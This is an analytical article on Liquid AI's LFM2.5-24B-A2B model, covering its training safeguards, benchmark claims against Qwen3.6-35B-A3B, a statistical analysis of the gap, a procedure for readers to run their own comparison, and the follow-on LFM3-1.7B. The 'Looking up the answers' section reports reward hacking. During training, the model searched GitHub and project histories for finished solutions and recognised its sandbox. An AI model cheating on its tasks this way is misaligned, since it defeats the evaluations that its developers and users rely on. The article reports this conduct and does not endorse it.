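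The proxy allows training inside a harness without modifying the harness. A harness exchanges text with a model, but GRPO has to adjust the probabilities of the exact tokens the model generated, and the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. For example, the model might generate "effective" as "effect" and "ive", while the tokenizer encodes the whole word as one token. If the training engine worked from the text, it would adjust the probability of a token the model never generated. The system therefore checks for such mismatches.

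It also checks that each record is linear, meaning that each step continues the text of the one before. A harness can break this by shortening the conversation when the context window fills up. The model then writes its next call after a text that differs from the recorded one, so a training program that joined the pieces would compute the wrong probabilities.

The system's third safeguard, Rollout Routing Replay, is for mixture-of-experts models. The rollout and training engines run the same model with slightly different code, and small rounding differences can change which experts the router selects when two scores are nearly equal. With 38 routing decisions per token, this could happen often. To prevent it, the training engine reuses the expert choices recorded during rollout. LFM2.5-2.6B does not appear to have experts, so it would not have needed this safeguard. This suggests that Liquid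 AI built the system for its mixture-of-experts models as well, and probably used it or something close to it for LFM2.5-24B-A2B.

### What Liquid AI has not published

The weights are public, but the October announcement does not give enough detail for anyone outside Liquid AI to repeat the training. It omits the sources of the 33 trillion tokens, the size of the fine-tuning set, the teachers, and how Liquid AI balanced their feedback. For the last stage, it lists the harnesses but not the number of tasks or the reward, so the three-part reward is known only for the smaller model.

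There are also no scores from between the stages. Outsiders can measure the effect of post-training as a whole by comparing the base model with the finished one, but they cannot tell how much of it came from the specialists and how much from practice inside harnesses. A developer who wants to adapt the base model for agents can follow the general order of the stages, but would have to find out by experiment how much of each to use.

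### Looking up the answers

Reward hacking appeared while Liquid AI was training the specialist teachers. Tasks for coding models often come from real software projects, where someone has already fixed the problem, and a reward based on the final result cannot distinguish a solution the model worked out from one it found. The model looked up finished answers in project histories and on sites such as GitHub. It also worked out that it was in a sandbox, which Liquid AI found more surprising. The New Stack, a technology news site, covered the episode on 18 October 2026 under a headline about a model cheating on coding tests and then recognising the sandbox. *What Liquid AI's test-cheating model means for you* (Owen, 2026) points out that this order does not show that one caused the other.

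Liquid AI says the behaviour looks as if it arose by itself but may come from similar patterns in the training data. The company tightened its sandboxes and says that all its published scores come from sealed test environments. Other models behave similarly. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak, and nearly all of them still tried to find the answers, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui regards this as a shortcut that models learn when their training environments leak answers. This differs slightly from Liquid AI's explanation, but both could be true, since a model could pick up the idea from text and then be rewarded for acting on it.

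Sealing the environments protects the scores but does not remove a teacher's habit of looking for finished answers. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that a student model cheated more after researchers fine-tuned it on a teacher that was good at cheating. On-policy distillation could have a similar effect, because a teacher with this habit will give high probabilities to commands that look for finished answers. Liquid AI does not say whether it retrained the affected teachers or how often the released model still behaves this way, which is one reason for users to check how an agent arrived at its result.

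## How to judge the claim that it beats Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Liquid AI's claim rests mainly on LiveClaw, where its model led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 48.09 to 38.19. That ten-point lead is probably too large to be luck, at least on the tasks in that test. But Qwen did better on several other agent tests, and an outside group measured a far higher score for Qwen than Liquid AI did, apparently with the same model and test. Liquid AI's figures support the more modest claim that the two models are about equally good as agents, and that each is better at some kinds of work.

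### What LiveClaw probably is

The results table in Liquid AI's announcement lists one test only as "LiveClaw". This is most likely LiveClawBench, which Samsung Research in Beijing and three universities created to test personal assistants, but other tests of OpenClaw-style agents have similar names, including ClawBench, ClawsBench, WildClawBench and Claw-Eval-Live. The calculations below that use the number of tasks assume the test is LiveClawBench.

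*LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes 134 tasks based on older agent tests and the ways people use OpenClaw, with real-life complications added. For example, an airline-booking task from an older test might also require the agent to check a calendar and read emails. Three reviewers examined each task, and the team repaired or removed any that failed review.

Each task runs in a container, an isolated software environment that starts from the same state every time. The containers hold working imitations of 22 services, such as email, a calendar and a shop, with their own web pages and databases. An email the agent sends goes into a database instead of to a real person. The agent can also run commands and edit files.

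In one task, the agent must tell the user's fellow travellers that a flight has changed. To do this, it has to read the user's calendar, which also lists medical, legal and interview appointments. After the run, a program searches the sent emails and saved files for words from those entries and deducts points if it finds any. This is one of 12 tasks that test safety as well as competence, while the other 122 test only competence.

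Each run earns a score between 0 and 1. Programs check the final state of the databases, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, grades open-ended work against a list of criteria. Long and colleagues ran every task three times with each model and reported three results:

| Measure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| Average score | The mean of all runs, with partial credit, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
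| Pass@3 | The share of tasks on which at least one of the three runs scored above 0.8 |
| Pass^3 | The share of tasks on which all three runs scored above 0.8 |

Suppose an agent notifies the travellers correctly in all three runs, earning 0.9 each time, but loses 0.3 in the third for mentioning a medical appointment. Its scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 average to 80 out of 100. The task counts as a success under Pass@3 and a failure under Pass^3. Pass^3 matters most to someone who plans to leave an agent unattended.

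Long and colleagues class 69 of the tasks as easy, 46 as medium and 19 as hard, based on how well the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro did on them. Scores averaged 17.4 points lower on tasks that left part of the user's aim unstated than on tasks with no such complication, and 11.6 points lower on tasks that involved several services.

A high score also depends on a model's willingness to act. Claude Opus 4.8, a generally much stronger model, scored slightly lower than Alibaba's small Qwen3.6-Flash. Long and colleagues attribute this to caution, because such a model may work out the right action but stop before sending the email or submitting the form. Some users would prefer that behaviour, but it lowers the score on this test.

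### The scores on seven agent and tool-use tests

LiveClaw is one of seven tests of tool use and agent work in Liquid AI's table that do not centre on software projects. Some test single skills. BFCLv4 tests calling external tools appropriately and WebArena Verified tests operating a browser, according to ASCII's *スマホで動くローカルAIが進化、ツール操作で大型モデル超えも Liquid AI「LFM3」発表*, a Japanese news article about a later release. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes AutomationBench as involving long tasks in business applications. The table below also includes Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, which has 30 billion parameters.

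| Test | What the model has to do | LFM2.5-24B-A2B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma 4 | Nemotron 3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutomationBench | Complete long tasks in business applications | 27.69 | 8.72 | 5.46 | 2.61 |
| BFCLv4 | Choose suitable tools and call them correctly | 65.01 | 65.00 | 57.09 | 53.78 |
| ToolSandbox | Use tools whose effects carry over to later calls | 80.71 | 75.02 | 72.09 | 75.13 |
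| LiveClaw | Act as a personal assistant across several services | 48.09 | 38.19 | 41.25 | 37.72 |
| PinchBench | Carry out practical tasks inside OpenClaw | 83.18 | 89.93 | 77.12 | 84.20 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Serve a bank's customers with the bank's tools | 8.04 | 7.63 | 4.54 | 7.01 |
| WebArena Verified | Complete tasks in a web browser | 26.75 | 37.62 | 25.62 | 28.69 |

Liquid AI says that its model "leads or matches the competition" on five of eight such tests. The eighth appears to be SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test on which Qwen leads by 15 points. The tally is accurate, but it counts small and large margins equally. On BFCLv4, the two models differ by a hundredth of a point. On τ³-Bench Banking, they differ by 0.41 points, less than one task is worth in a test of 200, and both fail more than nine times out of ten, so a bank could not use either for this work.

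That leaves three clear wins over Qwen (AutomationBench, ToolSandbox and LiveClaw), two practical ties and three clear losses. LFM2.5-24B-A2B came third of the four models on both PinchBench and WebArena Verified, behind Nemotron as well as Qwen. It beat Gemma on all seven tests in the table.

LFM2.5-24B-A2B leads by 48.5 to 46.0 on average over the seven tests, but only because of AutomationBench. Without it, Qwen leads by 52.2 to 52.0. Over all eight tests, Liquid AI's model leads by 48.8 to 48.5. These averages are crude, since a point on one test is not worth the same as a point on another, but they show that the comparison depends on which tests one includes.

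The announcement opens with LiveClaw and AutomationBench, the two tests where Liquid AI's model leads by the most. Luck has usually helped the best of several results a little, so repeating these tests would tend to produce smaller leads.

### How much of the LiveClaw gap could be luck

The 134 tasks are a sample of the many things that people might ask an assistant to do, and a different sample would produce a different gap between the models. The standard error (SE) estimates the typical size of such differences. For two models that attempt the same tasks once each, a simple formula is:

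SE = √( [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) − 2r√(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b))] / n )

Here a and b are the two scores as fractions, 0.4809 and 0.3819, and n is the number of tasks. The correlation r is 0 if the models' successes are unrelated and rises towards 1 as they succeed on more of the same tasks.

If r is 0, the standard error is 6.0 points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the measured gap of 9.9 points, from −1.9 to 21.7. This range includes zero, so the result would be compatible with the two models being equally good.

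In practice r is probably well above zero, because some tasks are hard for every model. Of the 17 models that Long and colleagues tested, 15 scored above 80 on the easy tasks, and none reached 30 on the hard ones. If r is 0.5, the standard error falls to 4.3 points and the range no longer includes zero. Liquid AI could calculate r exactly from the results for each task.

A narrower question is whether LFM2.5-24B-A2B would win again on the same 134 tasks. Only the variation between runs matters here, and Long and colleagues' results give a rough idea of its size. Qwen3.6-Flash passed 58 tasks in all three runs and 86 in at least one, so its result changed between runs on 28 tasks. That implies a random error of about 2.3 percentage points in its pass rate for a single run of the whole test, or 3.2 points in the gap between two models that vary this much.

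| Situation | Standard error of the gap | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same tasks, one new run of each model | 3.2 | 3.6 to 16.2 |
| New tasks of the same kind, r = 0.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 to 18.2 |
| New tasks of the same kind, r = 0 | 6.0 | −1.9 to 21.7 |

The lead on these tasks therefore looks solid. The model probably also leads on similar tasks, but that lead could be small. If Liquid AI averaged several runs of each task, the ranges would be narrower, but this wouldn't correct for an unusual choice of tasks.

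The formula treats each task as a complete success or failure, which overstates the error when a test gives partial credit. It also treats the tasks as independent, but many of the 134 share the same imitation services. A model that cannot use the imitation calendar will fail several tasks for that one reason, which makes the true error larger. The most important assumption is that Liquid AI ran both models equally well. These ranges would not reflect a mistake in how it ran Qwen.

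### An outside score of 70 for Qwen

There is some reason to suspect such a mistake. Long and colleagues tested a model they list as Qwen3.6-Flash (35B-A3B), which is probably the version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that Alibaba offers through its cloud service. Its average score was 70.2, whereas Liquid AI's table gives Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 38.19. The 32-point difference is more than three times the lead that Liquid AI reports, and far too large to be due to chance.

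The four LiveClaw scores in Liquid AI's table are more likely to be averages with partial credit, as 70.2 is, than a stricter measure such as Pass^3. Qwen3.6-Flash's Pass^3 of 43.3 is much closer to 38.19, but Pass^3 counts passes out of 134 tasks, and none of the four scores corresponds to a whole number of tasks. For example, 51 passes would give 38.06% and 52 would give 38.81%.

If Liquid AI left out the 69 easy tasks, that would explain more of the difference, since Qwen3.6-Flash would average 44.7 on the remaining tasks in Long and colleagues' results. But Liquid AI's comparison would then cover only 65 tasks. With r at 0.5, the standard error would rise to 6.1 points, and the range for the gap would again include zero.

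The settings may also have differed. A limit on output length can cut off a long chain of thought before the model calls a tool, and a program written for a different tool-call format may ignore the model's calls. Either problem can lower a capable model's score. Such a problem may explain why, in Long and colleagues' results, the dense model Qwen3.5-27B scored 31.6 while its sibling with 3 billion active parameters scored 54.0. Finally, LiveClaw could be a different test after all.

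The 48.09 for LFM2.5-24B-A2B and the 70.2 for Qwen come from different set-ups, so they don't show that Qwen is better. Liquid AI's comparison could still be fair if its set-up was harder for every model, but if it put Qwen in particular at a disadvantage, LFM2.5-24B-A2B's lead could shrink or disappear under a different set-up.

Some of Liquid AI's other results point towards the second possibility. In its table of 27 October, the older and smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 15.10 on the public part of AutomationBench. In a table from two weeks earlier, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 8.72 on AutomationBench. The smaller model also scored slightly higher on ToolSandbox (76.41 to 75.02) and was only 2.4 points behind on LiveClaw. The tasks may not have been identical in the two tables, and the larger Qwen was well ahead on WebArena Verified, so its set-up can't have been faulty on every benchmark. Still, the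 AutomationBench margin warrants particular caution.

### The same models scored differently in August and October

Liquid AI tested several small models in August and again in October 2026, which makes it possible to see how much its scores move when the models stay the same. The August figures appear in Hugging Face's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026), Liquid AI's article on its smaller model, and the October figures in Liquid AI's announcement of LFM3. Each cell in this table gives the August score and then the October one:

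| Test | LFM2.5-2.6B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFCLv4 | 56.88 → 55.89 | 50.56 → 55.12 | 60.13 → 62.83 |
| ToolSandbox | 77.83 → 78.04 | 75.55 → 75.40 | 76.44 → 76.41 |
| Claw-Eval, average | 62.85 → 62.63 | 62.28 → 61.96 | 66.53 → 66.53 |
| BrowseComp-Plus in OpenClaw | 26.89 → 26.33 | 24.46 → 24.67 | 27.23 → 38.00 |
| Multi-IF | 80.07 → 84.80 | 55.67 → 80.32 | 62.55 → 84.44 |
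| IFStruct | 85.49 → 82.18 | 36.25 → 87.05 | 78.50 → 89.20 |

The first four rows cover tools and agents, and nine of their 12 scores changed by less than a point. But Qwen3.5-9B's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research with a search tool, rose by 10.8 points, more than the LiveClaw gap. It was level with LFM2.5-2.6B on that test in August and far ahead in October.

The rivals' scores changed a lot on Multi-IF and IFStruct, which test whether a model follows instructions. In August, LFM2.5-2.6B led Qwen3.5-9B by 17.5 points on Multi-IF, but by October it led by only 0.4. On IFStruct, it went from seven points ahead to seven points behind.

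Between the two tables, the scores of Liquid AI's own model changed by an average of 1.7 points across the six tests, while Qwen3.5-9B's changed by 7.7 and Qwen3.5-4B's by 13.4. This is likely because a developer knows the best settings for its own model but has to work them out for others. Liquid AI may have corrected its Qwen settings or changed the tests. The errors do not always favour Liquid AI, since both Qwen models lost more than seven points on IFBench, another instruction test. But a ten-point lead over a rival in a single table is less certain than the sampling error alone suggests.

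### Does training inside OpenClaw give an unfair advantage?

Liquid AI trained LFM2.5-24B-A2B partly in the OpenClaw harness. If LiveClaw also runs in OpenClaw, as its name suggests, a model that wasn't trained in that harness could lose points for reasons that have little to do with its ability to plan or reason.

Many users will also run the model in OpenClaw. The practice that raises the test score also helps someone who wants an agent to sort email there, and a test in a neutral harness would be less informative for that person. The OpenClaw score is less useful to a company that has built its own harness, or to anyone whose harness changes its tools after an update, because the choice of harness alone can change a model's score by more than ten points.

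However, familiarity with OpenClaw does not explain the results very well. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B beat LFM2.5-24B-A2B by almost seven points on PinchBench, which runs in OpenClaw. LFM2.5-2.6B was also trained in OpenClaw, but Liquid AI reports a LiveClaw score of only 14.70 for it, below the 19.94 of Qwen3.5-4B, a model less than twice its size.

A more serious worry is that the training tasks may resemble the test tasks. Long and colleagues have published their tasks, along with records of agents attempting them, so any developer could study what earns a high score and build similar exercises without copying a single task. Liquid AI ran its tests in sealed environments, which stop a model from looking up answers during the test but do not affect what it was trained on.

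LiveClaw scores depend more on training than on size. Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, which came out two weeks after the 24B model, scored 45.60, higher than all three larger rivals in the table above. This could mean that Liquid AI has become very good at training agents, or that its training exercises have become more like the test. The published scores fit both explanations. Testing the models on new tasks that no developer has seen would help to tell which is right.

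### Is Qwen really 50% larger?

Liquid AI says that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has "~50% more total and active parameters" than LFM2.5-24B-A2B. This is roughly right for total parameters, since 35 billion is 46% more than 24 billion. But Qwen's 3 billion active parameters are only 22% more than LFM2.5's 2.45 billion. The 50% figure for active parameters comes from comparing the rounded numbers in the models' names, 3 and 2.

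Qwen's figure of 3 billion active parameters is also rounded and could mean anything from 2.5 to 3.5 billion. The true difference between the models' active parameter counts could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 43%.

LFM2.5-24B-A2B needs less memory because it has fewer total parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 12 gigabytes and Qwen about 17.5, not counting memory for the context. Having fewer active parameters would make it only modestly faster. Any larger difference in speed would have to come from other parts of the design, such as the short convolutions.

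The other two rivals are closer in total size to LFM2.5-24B-A2B. Nemotron has 25% more parameters and Gemma has 8% more, though Gemma's 4 billion active parameters are 63% more than LFM2.5-24B-A2B's. Liquid AI is right that its model is the smallest of the four in both total and active parameters, and matching larger models would itself be an achievement. For a buyer whose computer has limited memory, a tie with Qwen may be reason enough to choose LFM2.5-24B-A2B.

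### Tests by outsiders

An independent comparison of the two models would be more informative than further analysis of Liquid AI's table. Long and colleagues keep a public leaderboard for LiveClawBench. If LFM2.5-24B-A2B were tested there in the same way as Qwen3.6-Flash, which scored 70.2, the result would show directly whether the claim holds.

Newer tests can also help, because developers have had less time to prepare for them. The foundation behind OpenClaw released one, ShellBench, on 24 November 2026, six weeks after Liquid AI's model came out. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, says that its tasks come from patterns in real, anonymised conversations with AI. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that the 100 tasks combine short requests with the clutter of a real workspace, such as receipts, spreadsheets and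 exported calendars.

Rubio-Licht reports that agents using the leading models fail to fully complete four in ten of these tasks. That gives some context for a LiveClawBench score of 48, which may seem low, although scores on different tests are not directly comparable. ShellBench has 100 tasks, so its sampling error is slightly larger than LiveClawBench's, and a five-point gap between two models on ShellBench would mean little.

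Hugging Face's *WildClawBench* page describes a third test, with 60 original tasks such as clipping the goals from a recording of a football match. Each task is run under four harnesses. A model that leads in all four is probably the better agent, while one that leads only in OpenClaw may do so because it was trained in that harness.

### Running one's own comparison

Someone with a use in mind can learn more from running a few dozen of their own tasks than from these tables. The procedure below takes a few days, most of it unattended.

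1. Check the published scores first. If Alibaba reports a much higher score for Qwen than Liquid AI does on the same version of a test, one of them used settings that suited the model badly or unusually well. Their notes on settings may show which.

2. Collect about 40 real tasks, including some that are tedious and some with vague instructions. Write down what counts as success for each before running anything. For the housing briefing, this might be the right date for the law, a working link for every claim and no more than two pages.

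3. Use the harness that will be used in practice, and keep its version, tools and time limit the same for both models. Give each model the settings its developer recommends. Then run two or three simple tasks and read the full record, to make sure that the harness recognises both models' tool calls.

4. Choose versions that fit the same computer. If Qwen fits in the available memory only at 4 bits and LFM2.5-24B-A2B fits at 6, compare those versions, because they are the real alternatives.

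5. Run every task three times with each model, restoring the files and accounts to their original state each time. Use copies of anything the agent could damage.

6. Hide the models' names before grading. Check the files, emails and calendar entries that the agent actually produced, and not just its closing message.

7. Record the time per completed task as well as the success rate. Long and colleagues found that lightweight models often took more steps without scoring higher, so a model that writes faster does not always finish sooner.

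8. Compare the models task by task. Set aside the tasks on which both passed equally often, and count how many of the others each model won. If the models were equally good, a split of ten to two or worse would occur about 4% of the time, and a split of nine to three or worse about 15%. The first is fairly good evidence of a difference and the second is weak.

A test of 40 tasks can reliably detect only a large difference, about 16 points or more if r is 0.5. Confirming a ten-point difference, the size of the LiveClaw gap, would take about 100 tasks. If 40 tasks produce no clear winner, the two models are probably close enough for that user to choose by speed, memory or licence.

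## Which tasks and users it suits, compared with other local models

LFM2.5-24B-A2B suits agents that must follow detailed instructions and call tools. It is a weaker choice for programming and for questions it has to answer from memory. Two weeks after releasing it, Liquid AI brought out a far smaller model that does about as well on most of the same agent tests, and other companies have since released stronger models for programming. The 24B model is therefore the best choice for only a fairly narrow range of work.

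The nine remaining tests in Liquid AI's October table cover instructions, knowledge, mathematics and programming:

| Test | What it measures | LFM2.5-24B-A2B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma 4 | Nemotron 3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | 96.75 | 93.06 | 92.00 | 94.19 |
| IFBench | The same, with less familiar instructions | 74.69 | 64.21 | 47.44 | 71.67 |
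| Multi-IF | The same, over several turns and in several languages | 84.38 | 81.53 | 82.19 | 82.34 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 74.42 | 83.69 | 74.90 | 72.42 |
| HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) | Very hard questions from many academic fields | 7.40 | 7.69 | 8.57 | 5.65 |
| AA-Omniscience | Recalling facts without guessing | −24.90 | −24.35 | −59.39 | −3.58 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics problems | 96.04 | 96.73 | 95.66 | 96.40 |
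| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real faults in software projects | 51.00 | 66.20 | 25.80 | 53.40 |
| SciCode | Writing programs for scientific research | 32.71 | 37.35 | 35.42 | 27.78 |

### Following instructions

A typical IFEval task is to write a text of fewer than 300 words that uses the word "tenant" at least three times, and a program then counts the words. All four models score above 90, so the test no longer distinguishes them well. Scores are much further apart on IFBench, which uses kinds of instructions that models are less likely to have been trained on. LFM2.5-24B-A2B leads Qwen by 10.5 points and Nemotron by 3 on that test.

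The lead over Qwen is less certain than it looks, because other Qwen models' scores on such tests changed a lot when Liquid AI reran them. The Nemotron score is easier to trust, because Kahawatungu's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning*, a news article about that model, gives its IFBench score as 71.88, almost the same as Liquid AI's 71.67. But a three-point lead is small enough to be due to chance. LFM2.5-24B-A2B is probably at least as good at following instructions as any of the three rivals, but the size of any lead is uncertain.

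This skill is important for an agent because much of its work depends on standing instructions. A harness might require it to save files in one folder, ask before sending an email and return results in a fixed format. An agent that overlooks one of these rules can fail a task it otherwise handles well. But the tests check only whether the model follows instructions, so a housing briefing could meet every rule about length and layout and still give the wrong date for the law.

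### Knowledge, and a score below zero

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers, so a model that guessed would score about 25%. Qwen answers roughly 18 more questions correctly than LFM2.5-24B-A2B, which scores about the same as Gemma and Nemotron.

The HLE scores deserve little weight. All four models are within three points of each other, and the scores seem inconsistent with Liquid AI's earlier results. On 27 October, the company reported 16.41 for Qwen3.5-9B, more than twice the 7.69 it had reported two weeks earlier for the newer and larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Liquid AI probably changed the questions or settings in between.

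AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A model gains a point for each right answer, loses a point for each wrong one and gets nothing for declining to answer, so a model that declined every question would score zero. Scores are per 100 questions and range from −100 to 100. LFM2.5-24B-A2B scored −24.90, which means it gave about 25 more wrong answers than right ones for every 100 questions. It could have got 15 right and 40 wrong, or 30 right and 55 wrong, with the rest declined.

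For the models in its later table, Liquid AI also published the share of right answers, which makes it possible to work out the rest. These two models show how far the score can be from a plain measure of knowledge:

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFM3-1.7B | 7.07 | 6.57 | 86.36 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15.67 | 72.84 | 11.49 | −57.17 |

Qwen3.5-4B gave more than twice as many correct answers but scored far lower, because it answered almost every question. For an agent, a wrong answer is usually worse than none, since the agent may act on it. By this measure, LFM2.5-24B-A2B is about as unreliable as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, much less unreliable than Gemma and clearly more unreliable than Nemotron.

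Liquid AI recommends giving the model web search or retrieval for work that depends on knowledge. Retrieval means that a program finds relevant passages in a set of documents and adds them to the model's text. The advice makes sense for a model that is good at calling tools, and Liquid AI's later table offers some evidence for it, though not from the 24B model itself. Liquid AI ran HLE with and without tools:

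| Model | HLE without tools | HLE with tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LFM3-1.7B | 7.17 | 13.90 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 5.88 | 9.60 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.77 | 6.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.84 | 11.60 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.41 | 17.50 |

Both Liquid AI models improved a lot with tools, while Qwen3.5-4B did slightly worse. LFM3-1.7B with tools still scored below Qwen3.5-9B without them. Search supplies missing facts, but the model still has to work out what to look for and reason about what it finds. Search helps most with questions that one good page can answer, such as when a housing law takes effect.

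### Mathematics and programming

All four models score around 96 on MATH-500, so the test is too easy to help anyone choose between them. LFM2.5-24B-A2B trails Qwen by 0.69 points, which is three or four problems out of 500.

LFM2.5-24B-A2B falls furthest behind in programming. In SWE-Bench Verified, a model receives a problem report from a real GitHub project and must fix the code without being told which files to edit (C# Corner, *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*). LFM2.5-24B-A2B fixes about half of the 500 problems and Qwen fixes about two thirds, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

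The true gap may be larger, since Alibaba Cloud reports 73.4 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, seven points more than Liquid AI measured in the OpenCode harness. But Liquid AI reports higher scores for two other rivals than other sources do. It gives Gemma 25.80, compared with Alibaba Cloud's 17.4, and Nemotron 53.40, compared with the 51.56 that Kahawatungu lists. A harness suits some models better than others, so a programmer who does not use OpenCode will probably get somewhat different results.

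Even Qwen3.5-9B, an older model that fits in less than half the memory, scored 51.20 when Liquid AI ran it in OpenCode. In its notes on the February model, Liquid AI advised against using that model for coding. The October model has had much more coding training, including practice inside two programming harnesses. It can probably write the short scripts that an office agent occasionally needs, but someone who mainly wants help with programming has better options.

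### LFM3-1.7B, a fourteenth of the size

Liquid AI released LFM3-1.7B on 27 October 2026. At 4 bits per parameter it takes up about 1 gigabyte, so it fits on a phone. The following table covers ten tests that appear under the same name in both of Liquid AI's announcements:

| Test | LFM3-1.7B | LFM2.5-24B-A2B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena Verified | 38.42 | 26.75 | +11.67 |
| BFCLv4 | 71.39 | 65.01 | +6.38 |
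| Multi-IF | 89.10 | 84.38 | +4.72 |
| IFEval | 96.66 | 96.75 | −0.09 |
| ToolSandbox | 80.36 | 80.71 | −0.35 |
| IFBench | 73.03 | 74.69 | −1.66 |
| LiveClaw | 45.60 | 48.09 | −2.49 |
| SciCode | 28.47 | 32.71 | −4.24 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 43.40 | 51.00 | −7.60 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.37 | 74.42 | −11.05 |

The small model is well ahead at operating a browser and somewhat ahead at calling tools. The difference on LiveClaw is small enough that it could be run-to-run variation. The 24B model has clear leads only in science questions and programming. Liquid AI similarly concludes, from comparing LFM3-1.7B with other small models, that size matters most for knowledge and for coding as an agent.

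The table omits AutomationBench and AA-Omniscience because the scores may come from different versions of the tests. Liquid AI labels LFM3's scores on both "public", which normally means that they cover only the published questions, but the 24B model's scores have no such label. LFM3-1.7B's 41.29 on AutomationBench may therefore not be comparable with the larger model's 27.69. The τ³-bench scores also differ in scope, since the 24B model's covers only banking.

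Tests with the same name may have been run with different settings. The two announcements have no model in common, so comparing them would not reveal a change in how Liquid AI ran a test. LFM3-1.7B's 6.4-point lead on BFCLv4 is not much larger than the 4.6 points that Qwen3.5-4B gained between August and October with no change to the model. LFM3-1.7B's lead on WebArena Verified is more convincing.

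Such a small model may keep up because many agent tasks consist of familiar steps, like opening a calendar, finding an entry and copying it into an email. A model can learn these steps without storing much knowledge about the world. ASCII.jp accordingly suggests LFM3-1.7B for sorting email, managing schedules and extracting information from documents. Training exercises that resembled the tests could also have helped.

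LFM3-1.7B also has some practical advantages. Its context window holds 256,000 tokens, twice as many as the 24B model's, and it belongs to a family of six models that includes versions for images and sound. Liquid AI says developers can adapt each of the six to their own data on a single graphics processor. PyTorchKR found in mid-October that none of Liquid AI's ready-made fine-tuning notebooks directly covered the 24B model.

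A model whose context window fits a long document may still miss a sentence in the middle of it. On RULER 128K, which tests whether a model can find information in a very long text, LFM3-1.7B scored 65.56 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 87.11.

### What changed in LFM3

The new design still relies on short convolutions but adds sliding-window attention as a third way to mix information between tokens. Of the 24 layers, 13 are gated short convolutions, six are attention layers that can reach any earlier token, and five use sliding-window attention, which covers only 256 tokens. The convolutions now combine seven tokens instead of three. The sliding window can include a date given a few sentences earlier, which a single convolution could not reach, and the memory and computation it needs per token stop growing once it is full.

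Liquid AI found this mixture with the same kind of search that produced LFM2, this time on 14 combinations of hardware and software instead of one phone and one laptop. The hardware included a Raspberry Pi, Apple and AMD laptops, cloud processors and graphics processors. Sliding-window attention gave the best trade-off between quality and speed among the alternatives the company tried.

Three smaller changes affect the calculations inside the layers:

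- Each attention head has a gate that can shrink its output to nearly nothing when it has nothing useful to add.
- In the attention layers with full reach, the model rotates only half of each query and key according to the token's position. The other half can match on content at any distance.
- Each block rescales its output as well as its input, which helps to keep the numbers in a stable range.

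LFM3-1.7B also trained on fewer tokens, 22 trillion compared with about 35 trillion for the 24B model. The last 3.5 trillion, or 16%, were carefully chosen material with a larger share of tool calls and records of agents at work. The equivalent phase was less than 7% of the 24B model's training. LFM3-1.7B was then fine-tuned on examples totaling another 1.75 trillion tokens, a very large amount for that stage.

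After fine-tuning, Liquid AI used reinforcement learning on many subjects at once, from mathematics to database queries. For the LFM2.5 models, it had first trained a separate specialist for each subject. Liquid AI has not published a comparison that separates the effects of the new training and the new design, so it isn't clear which raised the scores more.

### Newer models from other companies

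Liquid AI chose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as its main rival, but Alibaba has since released two further generations, Qwen3.8 and Qwen4. This table sets LFM2.5-24B-A2B beside some of the alternatives. The sizes are for the parameters alone, at 4 bits each unless the table says otherwise, and the coding scores come from different harnesses:

| Model | Active parameters | Size | Licence | SWE-Bench Verified |
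| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFM2.5-24B-A2B | 2.45 billion | 12 GB | LFM Open License | 51.0 |
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 1 GB | LFM Open License | 43.4 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 3 billion | 15 GB | OpenMDW 1.1 | 51.6 to 53.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 17.5 GB | Apache 2.0 | 66.2 to 73.4 |
| Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B | 27 billion | 5.9 GB (under 2 bits each) | Apache 2.0 | 75.6 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 17.5 to 28.5 GB | Apache 2.0 | – |

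Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B, released by the American company PrismML on 24 November 2026, is a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model that takes up about 54 gigabytes at full precision. Each parameter in the compressed model can take only three values, −1, 0 or 1. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, the full model scores 80.6 on SWE-Bench Verified and the compressed one 75.6. By PrismML's figures, Ternary Bonsai's file is half the size of LFM2.5-24B-A2B's, and the model fixes about three quarters of the problems, compared with half for LFM2.5-24B-A2B.

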